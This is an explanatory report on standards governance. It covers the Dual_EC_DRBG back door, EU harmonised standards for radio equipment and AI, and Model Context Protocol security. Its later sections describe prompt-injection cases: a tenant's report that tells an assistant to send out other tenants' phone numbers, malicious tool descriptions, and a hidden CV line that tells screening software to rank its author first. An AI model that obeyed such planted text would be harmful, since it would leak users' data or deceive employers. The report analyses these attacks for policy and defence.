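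*t*P = *t*(*d*Q) = *d*(*t*Q)

So without finding *t*, he can take *t*Q from the output and multiply it by *d* to get *t*P, which gives him the next state. The 16 missing bits leave him 65,536 possibilities, but he can try them all and check each against the next few bytes of output.

Only someone who helped choose the points could plausibly know *d*. P was the curve's ordinary published base point. Whoever supplied Q could have picked a secret number *e*, set Q = *e*P, and calculated *d* from *e* with simple arithmetic. The resulting Q would look like any other point, and anyone else who wanted *d* would have to solve the problem that no one can solve. The standard way to rule this out is for the designer to publish a seed and derive Q from it with a hash function, which scrambles data in a way that nobody can steer. Nobody has published such a seed for the Q in the standard.

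### Warnings before publication

The National Security Agency (NSA), which both intercepts foreign communications and advises on protecting American ones, proposed the generator and supplied the points. It did so in a committee of the American National Standards Institute, where NIST staff worked with people from industry.

In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked a colleague on that project, Don Johnson, where Q had come from. Johnson replied by email that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. In the notation above, that means Q = *e*P, and whoever generated Q knew *e*. He added that Q could have been generated openly, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. NIST released the correspondence ten years later.

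Another committee member, Daniel Brown, had noticed the problem too. In January 2005 he and Scott Vanstone, both of the cryptography company Certicom, applied for a patent that described how someone who knew the relation between the points could recover the generator's output, and how to choose points that prevented this. In 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, followed by Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, found a separate defect. The generator discarded so few bits that a computer could tell its output from true randomness.

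NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG anyway in June 2006, in Elaine Barker and John Kelsey's *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators*, known as SP 800-90. The document contained three other generators, all much faster and none with a pair of unexplained points. The argument for including a fourth was that the others relied on hash functions and ciphers, so a generator based on a different mathematical problem might remain secure if someone broke those. That is a reasonable argument for including an elliptic-curve generator, but it doesn't justify that particular Q.

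Barker and Kelsey included an appendix on how users could generate their own points from a seed. But it recommended the supplied points as the way to avoid weak ones, and did not warn that whoever had made them might be able to predict the generator's output. Following this advice would have left a reader most exposed to the weakness.

### The 2007 presentation and the years after it

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, made the problem widely known in August 2007 with a short conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*. They could not calculate *d* for the official points, so they generated their own Q with a known *d*. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They said they were not accusing NIST of deliberately inserting a back door. They also suggested two repairs, discarding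 more of each output or generating a new Q for each use.

A committee could have quickly adopted either repair or deleted the generator. NIST instead kept Dual_EC_DRBG, without either repair, when it reissued the document in January 2012.

Cautious users could in principle protect themselves by generating their own points, but few did. One reason was the recommendation to use the official ones. Another was the government's testing programme for cryptographic products, which companies had to pass to sell to federal agencies. Steve Marquess, who managed that testing for the OpenSSL library, wrote in December 2013 that a product had to use the official points to pass, and that OpenSSL had asked and confirmed this. It was also easier for anyone who distrusted the points to pick one of the standard's other three generators. Marquess had just learned of a bug that stopped OpenSSL's version of Dual_EC_DRBG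 from working at all, and no user had ever complained.

RSA Security made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its BSAFE software library in 2004, so its customers could be using it in their products without having chosen it.

### Withdrawal and the 2014 review

On 5 September 2013, Nicole Perlroth, Jeff Larson and Scott Shane reported in the *New York Times* that classified memos leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness found in 2007. Within days NIST recommended that people stop using the generator and reopened the standard for comment, while denying that it would ever deliberately weaken a standard. It removed Dual_EC_DRBG from a draft in April 2014 and published the final revision without it in June 2015. NIST had kept the generator for six years despite the technical evidence, but withdrew it less than two years after it became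 a political issue.

NIST also asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a board of outside advisers, to examine how it develops cryptographic standards, and the committee recruited a panel of experts. The committee's July 2014 report concluded that NIST may take the NSA's advice but must be able to assess it independently and reject it where necessary. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and work more openly. In his own contribution, Edward Felten, a computer scientist on the panel, found that NIST had deferred to the NSA despite two clear warnings, either of which should have led it to remove the generator.

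The weakness remained in products after NIST withdrew the standard. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, 2016) reports that Juniper had been using Dual_EC_DRBG with its own point Q instead of the official one, and that an intruder replaced Juniper's Q with another in 2012. Anyone who knew the number matching the new Q could then read traffic that the firewalls were supposed to encrypt. Even a company that avoided the official point was therefore vulnerable to someone secretly replacing its own.

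### What the record shows about intent

The mathematics is not in dispute, and it is well documented that the NSA supplied the points, opposed generating Q openly, and saw the generator through to publication. The leaked budget papers describe a programme to influence commercial encryption standards and insert weaknesses into products.

Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept or used *e* or *d*. The *New York Times* described the memos but did not publish them in full. In December 2013, Joseph Menn reported for Reuters that RSA Security had received $10 million under a contract that made the generator its default. The company denied knowingly adopting a flawed one. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, called the agency's failure to drop support for the generator after 2007 "regrettable", but did not address how the agency had chosen the points.

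A deliberate back door is still the most likely explanation. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption method and a member of the 2014 panel, thought it almost certain. If the back door was not deliberate, an agency full of cryptographers must have made Q in the one way that creates a secret, refused an easy and well-known way to prove there was none, and then defended the result for years. But this is an inference from behaviour, and NIST should not have needed to settle the question, because it had enough reason to change Q once it knew that someone could hold the secret.

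### Duties would not have saved Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST could in theory have restricted Dual_EC_DRBG as it later restricted text-message codes. Suppliers would then have had to tell customers that an unknown party might be able to predict their keys, and offer another generator. Most customers would probably have switched, because Dual_EC_DRBG was slower than the other generators in the standard and gave ordinary users almost nothing in return. Text-message codes can still be worth using despite a warning, because the people who receive them may have no better way to log in.

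To carry out its duties, NIST also needs someone who is willing to describe the weakness. With text-message codes, the people who understood the risk had good reason to publicise it, and NIST's own staff wrote the blog post. With Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA knew most about the points but did not want the subject discussed, and NIST trusted the NSA. A rule that authors must disclose known weaknesses would have caught this problem only if NIST had treated an unanswered question about Q as a weakness.

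## European harmonised standards: legal effect limited where a standard falls short

NIST both wrote the standard that contained Dual_EC_DRBG and decided how long to keep it. The European Union (EU) separates those jobs for standards that support its product laws. Standards bodies write the text, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides how much legal benefit a company gets from following it. When part of a standard is too weak, the Commission can withhold the benefit for that part without waiting for the standards body to fix it.

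### How a standard gains legal effect

EU product laws set broad goals, called essential requirements, and leave most of the engineering to harmonised standards. The law on radio equipment, for example, requires certain connected toys to protect personal data but does not specify how.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) sets out the procedure. The Commission sends a request, with a deadline and requirements for the standard's content, to one or more of CEN, its electrical counterpart CENELEC, and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. Each body that receives the request has a month to accept or refuse. After a body's experts have drafted a text, the body and the Commission jointly assess whether it meets the request. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish a reference to it "without delay" in the Official Journal,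 the EU's legal gazette.

This citation creates the presumption of conformity. If a firm makes a baby monitor that follows a cited standard and an inspector thinks the monitor is insecure, the inspector has to show that it breaks the law. Without the presumption, the firm would have to show that it complies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities.

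Harmonised standards remain voluntary, so the firm could meet the requirement in another way. For certain products, though, it would then have to pay a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has approved to assess products.

A weak clause can therefore do more harm in a cited standard than in an IETF specification. A manufacturer that follows the clause gets a presumption in its favour, which the authorities have to overcome before they can act. A bank that follows the TLS 1.3 rules on early data gets no such presumption if it makes the same payment twice.

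### Formal objections

A national government or the European Parliament can file a formal objection to a harmonised standard under Article 11 of the regulation. It has to explain in detail why the standard "does not entirely satisfy" the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission then consults a committee or other experts before deciding. If it has not yet cited the standard, it can cite it in full, cite it with a restriction, or refuse to cite it. If it has already cited the standard, it can keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. It can also ask the standards body to revise the standard.

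This gives outsiders a way to force a decision, which Shumow and Ferguson did not have when they showed in 2007 how Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a back door. But a researcher or consumer group must first persuade a government or the Parliament to object, and Article 11 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. A restriction also changes only the standard's legal effect. It does not change products already in people's homes, and the text stays the same until the standards body revises it.

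The Commission can restrict a standard before first citing it, even if no one has objected. It restricted the cybersecurity standards for radio equipment after assessing them with CEN and CENELEC, and gave the ordinary citation rule, Article 10(6), as its legal basis.

### Three restrictions on EN 18031

In 2022 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support three cybersecurity requirements in the Radio Equipment Directive. They wrote EN 18031, which has a part for each requirement. The Commission cited all three parts in January 2025, about six months before manufacturers had to comply, but attached restrictions. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) sets out the restrictions and the reasons for them.

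| Part | Equipment | Legal goal | No presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18031-1 | Internet-connected radio equipment | Protect networks | If users may go without a password |
| EN 18031-2 | Equipment that processes personal data, including toys, childcare products and wearables | Protect personal data and privacy | If users may go without a password, or if toys or childcare products do not ensure parental control |
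| EN 18031-3 | Internet-connected equipment that handles money or virtual currency | Protect against fraud | If users may go without a password, and in all cases for the criteria on secure updates |

The password restriction concerns two clauses on default passwords, which appear in all three parts of the standard. They allow a manufacturer to let users choose not to set or use a password. The Commission concluded that a product with this option would not properly address the risk of unauthorised access. A manufacturer can keep the presumption of conformity by making users set a password, which costs very little.

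The second restriction protects children. EN 18031-2 lets manufacturers control access to a device by assigning rights by role, letting the owner of each function decide who may use it, applying a central policy, or using another method. The Commission pointed out that some of these methods might be incompatible with control by a parent or guardian. A talking toy could follow the clause and still let a six-year-old decide which strangers may send it messages. Here too, the manufacturer keeps the presumption of conformity if it builds in parental or guardian control.

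The restriction on updates gives manufacturers less help. EN 18031-3 accepts four ways of securing a software update: a digital signature, a secure connection, access control, or another method. The Commission decided that none of these alone is enough for equipment that handles financial assets. For example, a signature proves who made an update, but an attacker may still be able to install an older signed version with a known vulnerability. The restriction removes the presumption of conformity for these criteria, so a manufacturer can't regain it by combining a signature with a secure connection.

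The Commission also withheld the presumption of conformity from every section headed "rationale" or "guidance", because those sections explain and illustrate but do not set specifications. A manufacturer therefore cannot claim the presumption by following an example in one of them.

The Commission put the restrictions in a legal act, while the IETF prints a warning in the specification itself. An engineer who works only from a copy of EN 18031 could therefore miss the restrictions. But the engineer's company has a financial reason to find out about them, because they determine whether it can approve its own product.

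### When a product loses the presumption

A manufacturer may still sell a product that falls under a restriction. CAICT's *The European Commission has incorporated EN 18031 into the harmonized standard*, a notice from a Chinese government research institute, says that a manufacturer can declare conformity itself if it follows the standards and stays within the restrictions. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the design and issue a type examination certificate. IB-Lenhardt's *EU Cybersecurity Harmonization (With Restrictions)*, a test laboratory's notice to customers, also advises consulting a notified body about any device that falls under a restriction.

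The outside examination is a compensating measure, because someone other than the manufacturer has to check the product before it goes on sale. The manufacturer of a cheap camera will often require a password just to avoid the fee and the wait.

The decision is less useful for getting the standards fixed. It includes no request for CEN and CENELEC to revise the clauses and no date for a new edition. It is unclear whether they have amended the standards since. The Commission cited the 2024 editions by date, so it would have to cite a corrected text separately before manufacturers could rely on it.

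### The late standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the same system for "high-risk" AI, which includes software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or controls a safety function in a medical device. In May 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, was to deliver the standards by April 2025.

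JTC 21 missed that deadline, and the Commission set another in an updated request in June 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025, but slides from the Council of the EU give August 2026. The later date seems more likely, since the slides also projected delivery in the second half of 2026. Either way, the deadline has passed, and in October 2026 all but one of the standards the Commission needs for the Act were still in development.

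The exception is EN 18286, which covers the quality management system a provider must have under Article 17 of the Act. adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reported that the draft was open for public comment from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that providers who follow the standard will have a presumption of conformity with Article 17, and mentions no restriction.

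Quality management was probably one of the easier subjects. It concerns how a company runs itself, including who is responsible for compliance, how staff test a system and what they do after an incident. A company can meet every quality management requirement and still sell an AI system that an attacker can manipulate.

The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, should deal with such attacks. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed it as in development, along with the drafts on risk management, bias, data quality and human oversight. The draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. ETSI has a separate AI security standard, EN 304 223, but the Commission has not cited it under the Act.

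### Publishing first and answering comments later

CEN and CENELEC tried to make up time by shortening their procedure. A draft European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which the national bodies vote and comment, and then a Formal Vote on the revised text. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), the two organisations' technical board decided in October 2025 that JTC 21 could publish a draft without the Formal Vote if the enquiry vote was positive. The board also asked for small drafting groups of experts who were already active to finish delayed texts.

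The board also decided that if a draft skips the Formal Vote, JTC 21 will address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it will start preparing immediately after the first is published, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A national body could therefore point out a serious weakness during the enquiry, and the standard could still be published without a fix.

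This is a limited remediation path. It goes further than the IETF's rules because it names the committee responsible and specifies when work will start. But it sets no completion date and doesn't require the published standard to list the comments that JTC 21 has put off. In that respect it is worse than the IETF's 2014 clause, which at least calls for a prominent warning.

This shortcut may not have been used for EN 18286. Nearly six months passed between the end of its enquiry and its adoption, which left time to answer comments. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported that by December 2025 JTC 21 also had a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments.

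The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, while supporters thought they balanced urgency with transparency. The public enquiry does remain open to everyone, as supporters say, but the right to comment is worth less if the committee can publish before responding to the comments. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the related problem of secrecy in a request to the Commission, announced in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

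### The Omnibus dates

Partly because standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up, the EU postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

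The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply even if prEN 18282 is still a draft. That gives JTC 21 a firm date to work towards and prevents slow drafting from delaying the duties indefinitely. But a provider may have to comply in December 2027 without a cited standard to follow.

### Articles 15, 40 and 41

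Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must resist attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks specific to AI:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from;
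- model poisoning, in which he tampers with a ready-made component used in training;
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err;
- attacks on confidentiality, for instance to extract private training data;
- attacks that exploit flaws in the model.

The list doesn't mention prompt injection, in which an AI system mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction. Prompt injection still seems to fall under Article 15, since the attacker supplies an input designed to change the system's output.

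The presumption of conformity in Article 40 of the AI Act applies to systems that follow cited standards "or parts thereof", and only for the requirements those parts cover. The Act therefore allows partial citation, just as the Radio Equipment Directive did for EN 18031.

Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text. It can do this only if it hasn't already cited a standard for the same requirements and doesn't expect to within a reasonable time. Common specifications also carry a presumption of conformity. A provider that doesn't follow them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

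These rules apply to high-risk systems. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It refers the makers of those models to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

### Partial citation when there is no repair

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. An applicant adds a line in white text to his CV telling the software to put him first. A person wouldn't see the line, but the software reads it and ranks him first. Suppose also that prEN 18282 becomes a standard and requires providers to filter out hidden instructions, and that everyone involved knows the filters catch many of them but not all.

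The Commission could cite the standard in full. Article 15 requires only an appropriate level of security, and Article 9 lets a provider leave residual risk that it judges acceptable, so an imperfect filter might well be lawful. But full citation would give a company that installed the filter a presumption of conformity, even if its software were still vulnerable to a slightly better-hidden line. The authorities would have to prove that the protection was inadequate.

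The Commission could instead withhold the presumption of conformity for the filtering clause, as it did for secure updates in EN 18031-3. This would be more honest, because a company could no longer use the clause as proof of security. But the company would still have to comply with Article 15, and the restriction wouldn't give it a better filter. Nobody can tell the company how to stop all hidden instructions, whereas every manufacturer knew what to do instead when the Commission withheld the presumption for the password clause.

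Outside examination would also help less than it did with radio equipment. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, companies that sell recruitment or credit-scoring software assess their own systems whether or not they follow a harmonised standard, so losing the presumption would not send the CV software to a notified body. For biometric systems, however, a restriction on a standard does require a notified body to assess the part affected by the restriction. Even then, the notified body would have to use the same incomplete methods. It could test the system against known attacks but could not show that it would resist a new one.

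A conditional restriction on how the system is used looks more promising. The Commission could withhold the presumption of conformity if the software can reject an applicant without anyone reading his CV. The filter would be no more reliable, but the company would have a reason to keep a person in the process, which limits the harm when the filter fails. The password and parental-control restrictions have the same form, and they worked because the Commission knew which safeguard to require. For some AI systems, a suitable safeguard may be available outside the model even when the model itself cannot be fixed. It would be harder to find one for an agent that people buy because it acts without supervision.

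Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications when a standards committee is too slow or writes a bad text, but the Commission's drafters would not know how to stop every hidden instruction either.

### Delay or an incomplete standard

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Their case on timing was reasonable, because a company cannot easily design a product around requirements that are still changing. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal article from 2026, concluded that missing standards and guidance had made the original August 2026 deadline unrealistic for many businesses.

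BusinessEurope (2026), an employers' federation, focuses on how the EU produces standards. It wants a legal basis for funding harmonised standards, and it wants international standards to continue to take precedence. More money could well speed up committees that depend on experts' time. Relying on international standards is harder under the AI Act, because the Commission found that the international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, did not match the quality management system the Act requires.

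Digital rights groups such as EDRi opposed delaying the Act. Their strongest argument is that companies are already using AI to screen applicants and score borrowers, so delay leaves those people without the Act's protections. But groups can oppose delay without accepting hurried standards. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, and the European Trade Union Confederation can comment on JTC 21's drafts but have no vote. If JTC 21 puts comments off until the next edition, these groups lose their main influence over the current one.

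More time would help experts finish the parts of prEN 18282 that they already know how to write. Waiting for a defence against prompt injection is a poor reason to delay the whole standard, because nobody knows whether a reliable one will exist by December 2027. The Commission could cite the finished parts and restrict the rest, provided JTC 21 puts the unsolved part in a separate clause.

Waiting also allows more systems onto the market before the requirements apply. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule applies to systems for public authorities. A company that starts selling its CV software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without having to meet Article 15.

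## The Model Context Protocol: adoption ahead of the security model

Companies are connecting AI systems to email accounts, customer records and payment services while European committees are still drafting standards for those systems. Many of these companies use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. MCP became a de facto standard because developers found it useful.

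The first version of MCP had no rules on who may use a connection, and the maintainers have since added them in stages. MCP can also start programs on a user's computer in a way that security researchers consider dangerous but Anthropic considers expected behaviour. The protocol cannot stop a model from following instructions planted in the text it reads.

### One tool call

The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* defines three roles. The host is the AI application a person uses, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. A server is a program that offers the model data or functions, and the specification calls these functions tools. The client is a connector inside the host that exchanges messages with a server.

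Suppose Maria manages rented flats and has connected her AI assistant to a server that holds the repair records. She asks the assistant when the boiler in Flat 3 was last serviced.

1. The client requests the server's list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary English and the inputs it needs.
2. The host gives the model these descriptions together with Maria's question.
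3. The model writes a request to use a tool named "find repairs", with "Flat 3" and "boiler" as inputs.
4. The host may show Maria the request and ask her to approve it. The client then sends it to the server.
5. The server looks up the record and returns it, and the host passes it to the model.
6. The model writes the answer, which is that the boiler had its last service in March.

Until July 2026, the client and a remote server had to open a session before doing any of this. Each request now carries all the information the server needs, so a company can spread requests over many machines.

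The model never contacts the server directly. It only produces text, and the host decides whether to act on it, so many of the safeguards have to be in the host. Maria's question, the tool descriptions and the repair record also reach the model as text, which matters for the weakness that nobody can fix.

### From an experiment to half a billion downloads a month

Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025), a post by the maintainers, described MCP as "a little open-source experiment" that had become the de facto standard in less than twelve months. In December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools had adopted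 MCP, and that Anthropic still maintained the reference software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build clients and servers.

The latest adoption figures date from 28 July 2026. The project's release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads across its main SDKs, and more than a billion total downloads each for the TypeScript and Python SDKs. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads at more than 400 million, four times the figure at the start of the year. It also lists more than 950 servers in Claude's directory, which millions of people use every day.

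Download counts exaggerate the number of users, because automated systems may fetch the same library each time they rebuild a program. The figures also don't show how many servers hold anything sensitive. Still, the growth is real, and it affects both developers and maintainers. Once most large suppliers supported MCP, a developer who disliked its security had little reason to choose a safer protocol that few assistants could use. The maintainers now have to consider thousands of existing servers before they tighten any rule.

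David Soria Parra, one of MCP's inventors, wrote in March 2026 that the protocol had moved well past its origins as a way to connect local tools. He set four priorities for the year: scalability, communication between agents, governance and readiness for large companies. Security was not a separate priority, although large companies care about it. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reported significant progress on all four priorities.

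### Authorization, added in stages

Authorization is the step in which a server checks what a caller may do. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, lists how the rules changed with each version of the specification:

| Version | Change to authorization |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | No framework, so developers made their own arrangements |
| 2025-03-26 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
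| 2025-06-18 | Clients must state which server a token is for |
| 2025-11-25 | A new recommended way for clients to identify themselves |
| 2026-07-28 | A check on who issued a login response, and the deprecation of an older way for clients to register |

OAuth is a common way to give a program limited access to an account. Maria logs in to the repair service herself, and the service gives her assistant a token, a temporary pass, so the assistant never receives her password. The June 2025 change addressed the risk that a malicious server might obtain a token that also worked on Maria's repair records. The June version also improved the security advice for developers, according to the project's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* (2025).

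Authorization remains optional. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official list of differences in the July version, lists no change that makes it compulsory. Leaving it optional is reasonable because a program that fetches the weather on one person's laptop hardly needs a login, but it becomes risky when someone reuses such a program for another purpose. The NSA gives the example of a weather server that a developer puts online without restrictions and someone later adapts to handle sensitive data about the people or property at a location.

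Like the kettle standard's lack of an automatic shut-off, this was a missing feature. OAuth was well established by 2024, and Anthropic could have included it. Leaving it out was defensible for an experiment with local tools, but much less so once companies began putting servers on the internet. The first authorization framework arrived about four months after the launch.

A better specification doesn't update existing servers. Dhamsania warns that anything built in the first year probably relies on assumptions that the specification has since dropped. Large suppliers can keep up. GitHub (2026), for example, announced its server's support for the July version five days before the official release. A small firm that paid a contractor for a server in early 2025 may not know that a new version exists.

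### Commands that start local servers

A remote server runs on somebody else's machine, and the client reaches it over the internet. A local server runs on the same machine as the host, and the client starts it by running a command from a configuration file. The client and server then exchange messages through "stdio", the standard input and output channels that an operating system gives every program. If an attacker can change the command, the client will run whatever the attacker chooses.

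In April 2026 OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* described this as a systemic flaw in the official SDKs. The company's researchers first noticed it in GPT Researcher, an open-source tool that let users enter the command for their own server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, they found that any command ran on the machine hosting the tool, even if no MCP server started. They traced the behaviour through an adapter by LangChain, a maker of agent software, to Anthropic's original code.

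OX Security described four ways in which an attacker might get control of the command:

- A web application accepts the command from its users.
- A product restricts the commands, but an attacker gets round the restriction.
- An AI coding tool reads planted text and changes its own configuration.
- A user installs a malicious server from a public directory. OX Security submitted a harmless test package to eleven directories, and nine of them accepted it.

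The researchers also ran commands on six live commercial platforms. Their more than 30 disclosures to software makers led to at least ten entries rated high or critical in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. When OX Security published its list of ten affected products, it marked three as patched.

OX Security's exposure figures need more caution. It counts more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 servers reachable from the internet and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These are estimates from a security vendor that announced new product features against the flaw in the same post. A downloaded SDK is dangerous in this way only if an untrusted person can influence the command, and the download count doesn't show how often that is possible. The six platforms and the catalogue entries are better evidence that the problem is real.

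OX Security asked Anthropic to change the SDKs to run only approved commands, or only programs declared in advance in a manifest. Anthropic declined and described the behaviour as "expected". In a statement quoted by ITPro, Anthropic argued that this was not a valid vulnerability because it requires "explicit user permission for the file change". Other companies took a similar view. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, LangChain replied that application authors have to check untrusted input, and the makers of the coding tool Cursor said that users must click to accept a change. Google called it a known issue with no fix planned in the near term.

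Anthropic updated its security policy afterwards to warn developers to use MCP adapters, particularly the stdio ones, "with caution", and to emphasise that they are responsible for securing the code.

There is a good case for Anthropic's position. The function exists to start a program, and a program that starts can do harm whatever the command looks like. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* makes the same point: a malicious local server can already run any code "by virtue of being run". A software developer commenting on the Tom's Hardware article argued that a list of approved commands would achieve nothing, because an attacker who controls both the command and the server could move the harmful code into the server. OX Security's findings support him to some extent, since one of the ten products had such a list and the researchers got round it.

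That argument works best for malicious servers in public directories. It is weaker for the web applications, where the attacker controls only the command and the victim is the company running the site. There, the attacker is the one giving permission, so his consent doesn't protect the company. Anthropic's point about permission also fails for Windsurf, a coding tool in which OX Security found that planted text could cause a command to run without any action by the user. An SDK that refused undeclared commands by default might have prevented the harm, though one can also blame Windsurf for not asking the user.

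OX Security argues that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them can't each discover the same danger. The argument is persuasive because ten products made related mistakes with the same function. The MCP SDKs could disable arbitrary commands by default and let developers turn them on with a setting, as TLS libraries do with early data. This wouldn't stop every attack, and it would break some applications, but developers would have to make a deliberate choice.

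This meets the rough test for a trade-off. A company can give up some convenience and run local servers in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can reach. The project's policy states that stdio "is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server. But the policy is written mainly for people who report bugs, so a developer who just wants to connect a calendar may never read it.

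### Text that a model treats as an instruction

Suppose one of Maria's tenants reports a leaking tap and adds a line telling any AI assistant to send him the other tenants' phone numbers. Maria's assistant later reads the report. If it can also read her contacts and send email, it may send him the numbers, using a valid token and a properly started server. This is prompt injection, and it has no reliable fix because models take in instructions and data as the same kind of text.

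A malicious server can influence the model even if Maria never opens a report. The model reads the descriptions of all connected tools before it chooses one, so an instruction hidden in one server's description can affect how the model uses another server. Under the specification, developers are to treat descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server can also label its tools, for instance as "read-only", but a malicious server can use false labels.

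The specification relies mainly on user consent. Its principles require hosts to get the user's explicit agreement before using any tool or sharing data with a server. However, it also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This statement is on the specification's front page, so it is fairly prominent by the standard of the IETF's 2014 clause on known limitations.

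The admission is probably still in the current version. The Model Context Protocol project's July 2026 draft keeps the security section and the same opening principles, and the official changelog lists no changes to that section.

The consent rules are weaker than they look. The specification follows the IETF convention that "MUST" and "SHOULD" have their formal meaning only in capital letters. The consent principles use a lowercase "must", and the only capitalised keyword in that section is the "SHOULD" in the advice to build consent into applications. A product that never asked Maria's permission would therefore not break any formal requirement in that section.

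Even when a host asks for consent, the safeguard is imperfect. Maria may approve a request to "find repairs" without seeing the text that prompted it, and after the fiftieth request she may stop reading them. The NSA notes that a server she has already approved can often change what it does without triggering a new request. In one demonstration, researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server showed a harmless description when the user installed it and a different one later, and the assistant then exposed the user's messages.

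Each extra server gives an attacker another place to plant text. Dhamsania reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, achieved a 78.3% attack success rate against an agent with five servers. He doesn't say which models or attacks the team used, and he took the figure from another company's blog, so it is a poor guide to the risk for any particular product. But adding servers plausibly does increase the risk, because planted text can do more harm through an assistant that can read private data and send messages than through one that can only look up the weather.

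### The NSA's assessment

The NSA published the most authoritative outside criticism, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, in May 2026. The agency concluded that "MCP's rapid proliferation has outpaced the development of its security model". It compared MCP with early web protocols, whose flexible and incomplete designs gave developers freedom but left them unsure how to use the protocols safely. The NSA's motives matter less here than they did with Dual_EC_DRBG, because anyone can check its claims against MCP's public specification.

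Many of the gaps the NSA found are ordinary. Developers often leave out authentication, and those who include it rarely separate permission to read a record from permission to delete it. The core specification doesn't require tokens to expire. It offers only basic guidance on logs, so a company may be unable to reconstruct what an agent did. MCP also doesn't prevent a repeated message from taking effect again. The NSA recommends adding expiry times and replay protection, which a bank would also need if it accepted payments as TLS early data.

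The NSA thinks that patching individual programs will not be enough. It argues that agents bring problems that traditional security practice often overlooks, such as one agent accepting another's output without checking it. It says organisations have to deal with these problems at every stage, from protocol design to daily monitoring. It also identifies gaps that "must" be addressed before anyone can confidently use MCP where security is critical.

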